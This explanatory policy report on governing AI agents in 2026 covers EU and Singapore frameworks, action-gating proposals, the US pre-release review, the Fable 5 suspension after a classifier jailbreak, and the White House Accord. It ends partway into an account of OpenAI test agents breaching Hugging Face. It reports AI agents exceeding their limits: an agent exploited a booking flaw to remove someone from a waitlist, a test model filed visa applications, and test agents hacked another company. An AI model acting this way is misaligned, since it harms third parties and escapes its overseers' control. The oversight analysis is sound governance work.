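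There is little official guidance on agents, and the Commission describes its views on them as "only preliminary". However, its transparency guidelines, which appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, contain wording directed at agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) adds that, under these guidelines, a deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. By that definition, the logistics company would be a deployer from its first day with the office agent. The definition does not settle when one manager's instruction turns the company into a provider, but the Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25, which could answer that question. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI"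 once, in a list of technologies that notified bodies may be qualified to assess. These bodies have no role in most Annex III uses, so they will assess few office agents.

Who supervises an agent depends on who built it. When one company develops both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises the agent, with exceptions for areas such as policing and regulated products. When a vendor builds an agent on someone else's model, a national authority usually supervises it. The AI Office can enter business premises, order access to a system and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to comply. The Commission has started to scrutinise the largest developers, and in November 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

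## Singapore's framework for agents in ordinary organisations

Most office agents fall outside the high-risk class of the EU's AI Act, and no national regulator could examine them one by one, because any firm can set up a new agent in an afternoon. Singapore has written guidance for organisations to apply to their own agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, released the first version on 22 January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), presented it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies.

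Compliance is voluntary, although Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company does not have to show its assessment to anyone, and the framework gives IMDA no power to stop an agent. Each organisation reviews its own agents, so when it also builds them, the most independent reviewer may be another department. The framework's standard is that the risk remaining after all precautions should be "tolerable", as judged by the organisation itself.

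### Assessing and limiting an agent in advance

IMDA asks organisations to consider first whether a job suits an agent, since ordinary software with fixed steps does some jobs better. They then assess how likely a mistake is and how bad it would be. The factors include autonomy, reversibility and sensitive data, as in the ARC framework, along with how much error the work can tolerate and how complicated it is. Access to the open web raises the risk because attackers can plant instructions there. Using a vendor's agent also raises the risk if the customer can't see how it works. Unlike ARC, IMDA gives no scores, so two careful companies could reach different answers about the same agent.

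One of the framework's case studies covers Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company that built an agent to handle its own employees' IT requests. Before switching the agent on, Dayos scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
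|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the employee who made it; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Dayos assigns tiers to requests rather than to the whole agent, so one agent can reset passwords alone while having no power over security settings. But the agent reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is, so if it misreads one, the request could get too little supervision. Even though a password reset is easy to undo, if the agent gives the new password to an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads before the next audit. Dayos reports that the agent saves it $121,000 a year in software licences,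 but the case study includes no error rate.

IMDA recommends that organisations then limit the agent to the tools and data its task requires, and that users not be able to give it permissions they lack themselves. Like Nannini and colleagues, IMDA prefers that software outside the model enforce these limits. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, applies this to payroll. Each month its human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Separate hardware blocks anything beyond those terms, and the agent never receives salaries or account numbers, so a fraudster who tricks the agent cannot get them from it.

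### Which actions need a person's approval

The framework's main control while an agent is acting is a checkpoint, where the agent must stop until a person approves its next action. IMDA suggests four kinds of action that should trigger a checkpoint.

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
| High stakes | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law; actions that may create legal liability |
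| Irreversible | Permanently deleting data; sending messages; making payments |
| Unusual | Opening a database outside the agent's job; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median |
| Chosen by the user | Purchases above an amount the user has set |

Read literally, the second row would require a clerk to approve every email and every 50-dollar refund. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight becomes impractical at scale, and describes agents that need approval only for payments above a preset amount. Each organisation therefore has to choose its own threshold, and IMDA provides no method for doing so. Comparing the expected loss with the cost of a clerk's time, as for the refund agent, would be a reasonable start. Under the third row, the organisation doesn't have to predict which actions will be dangerous, but it does have to know what normal behaviour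 looks like, which is difficult for an agent with a new job.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a programmer has permanently allowed a command that fetches a page of documentation, and the agent later adds an instruction to it that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again. Without that safeguard, approval of a harmless command could also cover a harmful one that looks similar.

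IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require the approver to give a written reason. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action until someone can approve it.

### People, tests and changes

IMDA divides responsibility inside an organisation among four groups. Senior leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. For an agent that drafts sections of internal reports, PwC Singapore also makes one person, the use case owner, responsible for whether the task is appropriate and properly supervised. This resembles the Pentagon's use of identifiable signatories, but IMDA's framework does not require a use case owner. It recommends linking each agent's digital identity to a user, a department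 or a supervising agent. A link to a supervising agent identifies a responsible person only if someone has recorded who is responsible for that agent.

If a vendor supplies the agent, IMDA advises the customer to settle security and data protection in the contract and to ask for logs of what the agent does. A small firm that cannot negotiate these terms should reconsider the purchase or give the agent less access, which it can do without the vendor's agreement.

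Before deployment, the organisation should test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools and copes with errors. IMDA recommends examining every step as well as the final result. In a trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, an agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. A tester who checked only whether the form was complete would have missed this. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use all the information it had.

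Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an agent belonging to the property company City Developments Limited for data leaks by logging in to seven accounts with different access rights. A tester using an account cleared only for property data, for instance, might ask indirectly about a hotel's revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

IMDA considers such tests a baseline and recommends releasing agents gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own developers in October 2025, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It later began to extend them to other agencies. IMDA also recommends that organisations decide in advance which changes will reopen a review. A reworded instruction may need only a light check, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. As written, this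 is stricter than California's list of such changes for driverless cars, which leaves out new driving software. In Singapore, however, nobody outside the organisation checks that the review took place.

Users also have duties. Customers should be told that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who supervise agents need training in how agents fail, and enough practice to do the work themselves if an agent breaks down.

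IMDA has since tried to make testing easier. On 14 October 2026 it released a testing starter kit that covers the tools an agent uses, the information it accesses and whether it stays within its permissions, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms the same day. The scheme could help companies find competent outside testers, but it does not require companies to hire them.

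### Demanding evidence before the act

A different proposal would control only what the agent does, not how it reasons. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) observes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* that institutions do not monitor how doctors, judges and financial officers think, but require evidence when they are about to act. An American doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions with other drugs, and a valid registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration. Similarly, a company may require an invoice and a second signature before its finance officer makes a payment.

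Under this proposal, the agent has no power to carry out designated high-risk actions itself. Suppose it wants to release new software to customers:

1. The agent declares what it intends to do. A control program, the hub, issues a random identifier for that one action and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent collects a signed statement from each independent source. The testing system reports whether the software passed its tests, the code-review system reports how many people approved it, and a security scanner reports any serious flaws.
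3. The hub checks that the signatures are genuine, that each statement carries the right identifier and that none has expired. The agent cannot forge a statement or reuse one from last week.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved it, no comments may remain unresolved, and the scanner must have found no serious flaws. If anything is missing, the hub refuses.
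5. If the evidence satisfies the rule, the hub performs the action or gives the agent a narrow permission to perform it. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

A rule that refuses whenever the tests have failed has an advantage over a checkpoint where someone clicks "approve", because a tired manager may not notice the failure. The company could also replace the model without changing the rule.

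The proposed system cannot determine whether an agent is acting for a good reason, so an agent that breaks a harmful plan into individually legitimate steps will pass every check, as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes, just as a doctor can write a valid prescription for an improper purpose. The hub can verify that the right source signed a statement, but not that the statement is true, and facts may change between the check and the action. The system imposes no conditions on actions that nobody has classified as high-risk. Collecting evidence takes time, so the system suits rare, serious actions better than thousands of small ones. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a working demonstration but gives no results from real use.

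The Straits Times describes an incident in Australia that shows how hard it can be to classify actions by risk. A user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. Few people would consider booking a gym class a high-risk action, and the person removed had no say in what the agent was allowed to do.

The analogy with doctors also supports reviewing the agent. A doctor needs years of training and a licence before anyone asks for evidence about a particular prescription, and the drug registration in Salfeld-Nebgen's own example is a check on the doctor. Institutions therefore govern both actors and actions. The two approaches also overlap because IMDA's checkpoints apply to actions and Salfeld-Nebgen's hub needs someone to decide beforehand which actions are dangerous. They still differ in whether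 a person's judgment or a set of verified facts permits an action.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The program that caused the loss contained no AI, but it acted quickly, without approval and with access to real money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in an October 2013 order.

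Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code on its servers. The function sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, and relied on a counter to stop it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, engineers wrote code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

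When the market opened, the switch started the old function on the eighth server, and it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Staff had been sent 97 automatic emails mentioning Power Peg before the opening, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which then malfunctioned too.

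SEC rules already required brokers with direct market access to block orders automatically before they reached an exchange if the orders exceeded preset credit or capital limits or looked erroneous. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unexplained trades accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop new orders. It accumulated unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate, Knight would have passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for any human approver to react.

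This is strong evidence for automatic limits at the point of action. Most of the orders were small and looked ordinary, so a check on each one might have passed them. The most useful control would have been a running total, or a comparison between the shares customers had asked for and the shares Knight was sending out. Likewise, an agent that may pay up to $10,000 without approval needs a daily limit, or it could send $9,900 a hundred times.

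Knight lacked the required limits even though the rule was in force, and the SEC penalised it only afterwards, when Knight agreed to pay $12 million. For agents that can move large sums, an outside reviewer could ask to see the system block an agent that tries to exceed its limit. That test would take minutes and would not require predicting what the agent might do.

### How permissions widen and approvals weaken

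Unlike Knight's limit, which never worked, other controls work at first and then weaken. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "authority creep". Financial firms introduce agents as cautious pilots, then gradually relax the need for confirmation and raise spending limits, until an agent has dangerous powers but is still governed by rules written for a pilot. The paper quotes an earlier account in which "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". The paper does not measure how common this pattern is, but a simple example shows how it can happen. If a manager doubles an agent's $500 limit every three months, the limit reaches $32,000 after a year and a half. Each increase may look reasonable compared with the previous limit, even if nobody would have approved $32,000 at the start.

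Raising a limit as evidence accumulates can be good practice if someone compares the new limit with the original assessment. Dayos plans to reconsider the tasks it keeps from its agent once safeguards have been shown to work in real use. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, has employees vet every message from outsiders before it reaches the company's public-facing agent, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent improves. Its case study doesn't specify how much improvement would be enough, and without a stated threshold the company could drop the control simply because it has become inconvenient.

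Joshi and colleagues propose writing the spending limit into a policy that software enforces outside the model. Raising the limit would then require authorisation and leave a record. Their prototype makes each decision in under 10 milliseconds, but it only simulates verifying approvers' credentials. A manager could still approve every increase without thinking, but an auditor could find out who did.

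According to Joshi and colleagues, the April 2026 guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve and two other US banking regulators excludes generative and agentic AI but leaves each bank responsible for governing them.

Human approvers similarly become less effective over time. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. GovTech found that its developers needed relief from constant approval requests, so it let them run agents in isolated environments where some commands need no approval. This is probably safer than asking people to approve hundreds of commands they no longer read.

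IMDA's May version suggests monitoring how often approvers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. The rejection rate can be hard to interpret. If an agent makes one mistake in 500 requests, an approver who catches every mistake has about a 67% chance of rejecting none of 200 requests. Their rejection rate would then be the same as that of someone who approves everything unread. Response times help more, since nobody can check a complicated contract in three seconds. Planted errors, like the fake requests that could keep the marketplace's clerks alert, are a stronger test. An approver who notices only half of all mistakes has about one chance in 1,000 of catching all of ten planted ones.

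### Agents that nobody approved

All these controls assume that an organisation knows it has an agent. But organisations are often unaware that they have OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that spread in early 2026. Anyone can install it and give it instructions through chat apps such as Telegram or Slack. It can compile research, answer customers and debug code, and users can add skills written by strangers. IMDA notes that OpenClaw's developers launched it with limited security controls, and explains in a separate case study that users must supply the missing safeguards themselves.

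An employee who installs OpenClaw on a work laptop may never ask for permission, so the company may never assess the agent. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, acknowledges in The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* that employees may adopt AI tools on their own initiative. National review is also difficult, because no vendor has to apply before each user sets up a copy, and withdrawing the original would not remove the copies already running. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) notes that variants such as NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw have appeared, and advises organisations to check each against their own security needs.

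The Cyber Security Agency issued its advisory on 28 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Agency published advisory on cybersecurity risks of OpenClaw* (2026). The software had spread months earlier. IMDA sensibly advises keeping OpenClaw away from financial systems and devices that hold sensitive data, using several narrow agents instead of one with unlimited access, and testing the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions. It also recommends human approval for financial transactions, data deletion and infrastructure changes, People Matters reports. But the people who most need this advice probably won't read it before installing an agent.

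Controls at the point of action work better here because the systems an agent uses can enforce them. If a company's payment system requires independent evidence for every large transfer, the rule applies whether the request comes from an approved agent or from OpenClaw. The protection is weaker when the agent uses an employee's own login, because its requests appear to come from the employee. IMDA therefore wants each agent to have a separate identity, but someone who has secretly installed an agent won't register one. Asking the employee to confirm large payments on a separate phone would help, provided the agent cannot control the phone. These controls don't protect the employee's personal email or the strangers the agent writes to.

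Singapore may add firmer rules. In October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore released guidelines on managing AI risk, according to The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?*. That month the digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament that the government was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*. These safeguards could include independently verifiable evidence that protections work, and tighter regulatory oversight. She opposed a rigid requirement for AI developers to give the government access to their models, arguing that it could make them less cooperative. On 4 November another minister, Jasmin Lau, still described safeguards and standards for agents as work in progress, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Rules for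 essential services would probably not cover an OpenClaw agent that an employee runs from a laptop at home.

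## The US government's review of new models in 2026

The United States, like Singapore, has avoided rigidly requiring developers to give the government access to their models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show officials their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export directive, and the company switched off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

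### From a 90-day draft to a 30-day order

The US government already tested new models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies choose whether to submit their models, and CAISI cannot stop a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions earlier agreements between NIST and developers including Anthropic. Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

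That month the White House drafted an order on frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Under the draft, which a source sent to Gizmodo, developers would have voluntarily given the government access to these models up to 90 days before a wider release. Trump called off the signing at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that several tech executives had objected, while Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

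The order he did sign, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), cut the window to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their cyber capabilities. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role. A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The 30 days cover only the period before those partners receive the model, so the general public may wait longer.

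Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence, permit or clearance. Formally, companies therefore decide on their own releases. A developer could ignore the order without breaking any rule in it, and officials who disliked a model after 30 days could not use the order to block it. But the clause limits only its own section, and the government's powers under other laws did not change.

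### The Fable 5 suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

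Amazon researchers then found a way round some of those safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. According to the text Bloomberg (2026) obtained, the company now needed an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination or any "foreign person". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

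Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only orally. The company's technical staff met officials almost every day.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and customers got Fable back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the public shutdown nearly 19.

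By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to certain future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside official testers, computing power for the tests, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Officials had published no standard for restoring a model, so outsiders cannot tell how much the decision depended on the new classifier and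 how much on the promises.

### A recall under export law

The government had never before applied export controls to AI models or to providing access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies one company that it now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect at once, which suits an emergency, and lets officials avoid writing a general rule that others could read and challenge.

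Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for Lutnick's order uncertain. One provision he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet the order covered nearly all foreigners everywhere. The rules do count some transfers inside the United States as "deemed exports", but only if someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner. Fable users type requests and read answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Commerce has also long treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

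Commerce would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If answers can leak the technology, giving access to a model starts to resemble exporting the technology. The essay counters that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program, yet the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports.

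Members of Congress questioned the order on 18 June in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), and a customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau for export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Was the order proportionate?

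American courts do not generally apply the four-question test, but it is useful for separating the strong parts of the government's case from the weak ones. The government's aim was legitimate. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, which is a good reason to keep it from hostile armies. The company also accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

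It is less clear whether the order served that aim. Anthropic repeated the Amazon report's work using other models. Several less capable ones found the same software flaws, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an attack. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, made by a Chinese company. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence officers could have got the same output from a domestic model while Fable was offline.

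Anthropic made that comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The comparison also covers only the output from one use of the bypass. Officials could reasonably fear that the same bypass would allow more dangerous work, at which Fable's underlying model is better than any other, and on 12 June they may not have known whether it would. The order made sense for a few days as a pause to find out, but it achieved almost nothing as a response to the output in the report. Including Mythos is harder to defend, because the reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards and Anthropic was already choosing who could use Mythos. However, some of the partners it chose were abroad, and an export rule could sensibly apply to them.

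Commerce had several milder options.

| Milder measure | What it would have done | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give Anthropic a few days to block the technique | Close the known gap while customers kept the model | Other gaps might stay open |
| Bar users in the listed countries | Match the military intelligence provision that Lutnick cited | Users can disguise where they are |
| Send all of Fable's cybersecurity requests to an older model | Remove the ability that officials feared | Relies on classifiers of the kind that the researchers had just got round |
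| Leave Mythos with approved US organisations | Keep defenders supplied | Foreign partners lose access |

A government that fears a foreign army could argue that the first three measures would compromise its aim too much. It would be hard to argue this about the last one, because Commerce adopted it two weeks later. Nobody has explained publicly why Commerce could not have adopted it on the first day.

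No public figure exists for the total losses over the 18 days. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but they kept access to its older models, so they lost only Fable's advantage over the next best model. Withdrawing Fable does less harm, but also achieves less, the closer other models come to matching it. Mythos had no equal, so its users lost more. Axios reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Businesses also learned that a product they had started to build on could be withdrawn in an evening. Users are still affected because the new classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often.

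Suppose, with invented figures, that the shutdown cost customers 10 million dollars a day and that a foreign operation using the model would do two billion dollars of damage. One day of shutdown is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of such an operation by half a percentage point. Eighteen days cost 180 million dollars and would have to lower it by nine points. Officials also learn more each day about how serious the gap is, and if what they learn is reassuring, the case for continuing quickly weakens. Shutting down Fable for a few days was defensible, but eighteen days probably were not, unless the government knew something it has not disclosed.

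The dispute also showed that there was no agreed measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started to draft one. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first two. The draft commits developers to act immediately on the most severe cases, but it does not set the score at which a government should withdraw a model, which only a government could decide.

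### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, went through a gentler process. At the government's request, the company first released it to a limited group. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls this a two-week gated rollout. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) dates the debut to 9 July and reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI beforehand. On 21 July, Google said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The framework that Trump had ordered did not yet exist when these events took place.

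The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It went through the text with companies the next day but does not plan to publish it. Much of what the public knows comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people briefed on the meetings. By their account, the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose a national security risk and are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the developer would limit employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from various parts of the government would take part in the review, so no single office would be responsible for the result.

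Officials have an argument for secrecy, since a developer that knows the benchmarks could train its model to do well on them, and published results might show an enemy what a model can do. But the executive order classifies only the benchmarking process, not the framework. A White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that this did not oblige anyone to "broadcast them to everyone", and that the administration was talking to many more companies than the three largest laboratories.

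De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that review before release is reasonable for models that can help both attackers and defenders, but she objects to the government's discretion. She points out that the government has long published the key lengths that trigger export rules for encryption while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the level of cyber capability that triggers a review without revealing the tests. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, says that America cannot regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

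Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect or disprove. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while companies that the White House didn't invite to the August meeting could not find out whether the framework covered them. Officials also haven't published how they choose trusted partners. Being chosen is valuable, because a bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can repair its software first. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year, so an order against its models alone was bound to look like punishment to some people. But the order came from a different department and followed a specific report, and OpenAI's gentler treatment may only mean that officials had learned from what happened in June. Published criteria would let outsiders check for favouritism.

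The word "voluntary" has meant less since June, because any developer that considers declining a review knows that Commerce can send a letter the same evening. De Mooy suspects that laboratories comply because resisting would be worse for them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which appeared on 13 October while the framework was still unpublished, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A formal licence of the sort that some bills in Congress would create has a published test, a deadline and usually an appeal. Developers may now carry much of the burden of a licence without those protections.

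### Models under review, agents outside it

The public information about this review concerns only the cyber capabilities of closed models, not the permissions or autonomy of agents. Executive Order 14409 mentions AI agents once, where it directs the Attorney General to prosecute people who use them to obtain data illegally. The framework may cover agents, but the people who described it to Axios did not mention them.

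If a developer submits the model that runs the marketplace's payment agent, the NSA may learn that the model is good at breaking into computers, but not which payments the marketplace lets the agent make without approval. A weaker model would fall below the threshold and get no review, even though an agent does not need to be good at hacking to empty a payment account.

A second gap is that the framework excludes open models, which anyone may download and run. It explicitly avoids restricting these models after release, and officials could hardly do so anyway because, as with OpenClaw, they cannot recall the copies. That is a reason to review open models before release, while a review could still make a difference. The counterargument is that foreign developers would keep publishing open models whatever the US government did, so a review would mainly burden American developers.

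Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, Axios reports. Testers learn more from a nearly finished model than from an early one, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for months, often to run agents. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The logs and locked rooms in the framework would help prevent model theft, but as far as is publicly known, the framework does not limit what a model's agents can reach during the developer's own tests.

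### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on the companies' own controls. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos among those who attended but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from June, towards what Trump called self-policing.

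The Accord addresses some matters that the June order leaves out. Its controls apply during training as well as after release, so they cover at least part of internal deployment. On agents' behavior, the companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. On 3 December, officials and the six companies set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

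| Layer of control | What the company must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment; keep models out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix faults | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
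| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor; see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Outside audits are an improvement on companies assessing themselves, though each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could reach incompatible conclusions about similar models. Each auditor's report goes to a committee of the audited company's own board. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become law.

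On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal policy on AI and report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, whose Pentagon post makes him one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before formal development. The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It has commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of three subjects.

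Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A benchmark of cyber capabilities would probably not have revealed this risk, because filling in a form takes no hacking skill. An auditor who asked which websites the model could reach during tests might have spotted it.

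The auditors will start at a disadvantage because the companies must hire them by 31 December but have until 31 January to adopt the minimum standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check.

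## OpenAI's agents in 2026

The White House Accord leaves most of the reviewing to the companies. OpenAI, one of the six that signed it, reviewed its own work poorly in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was testing them. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed at its highest level of cyber risk, and by the end of the month had reportedly shelved the next version.

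### The breach of Hugging Face

The July tests used ExploitGym, in which an agent receives software with a known flaw and must exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the safeguards in customers' versions. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Most of the damage came from agents built on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release.

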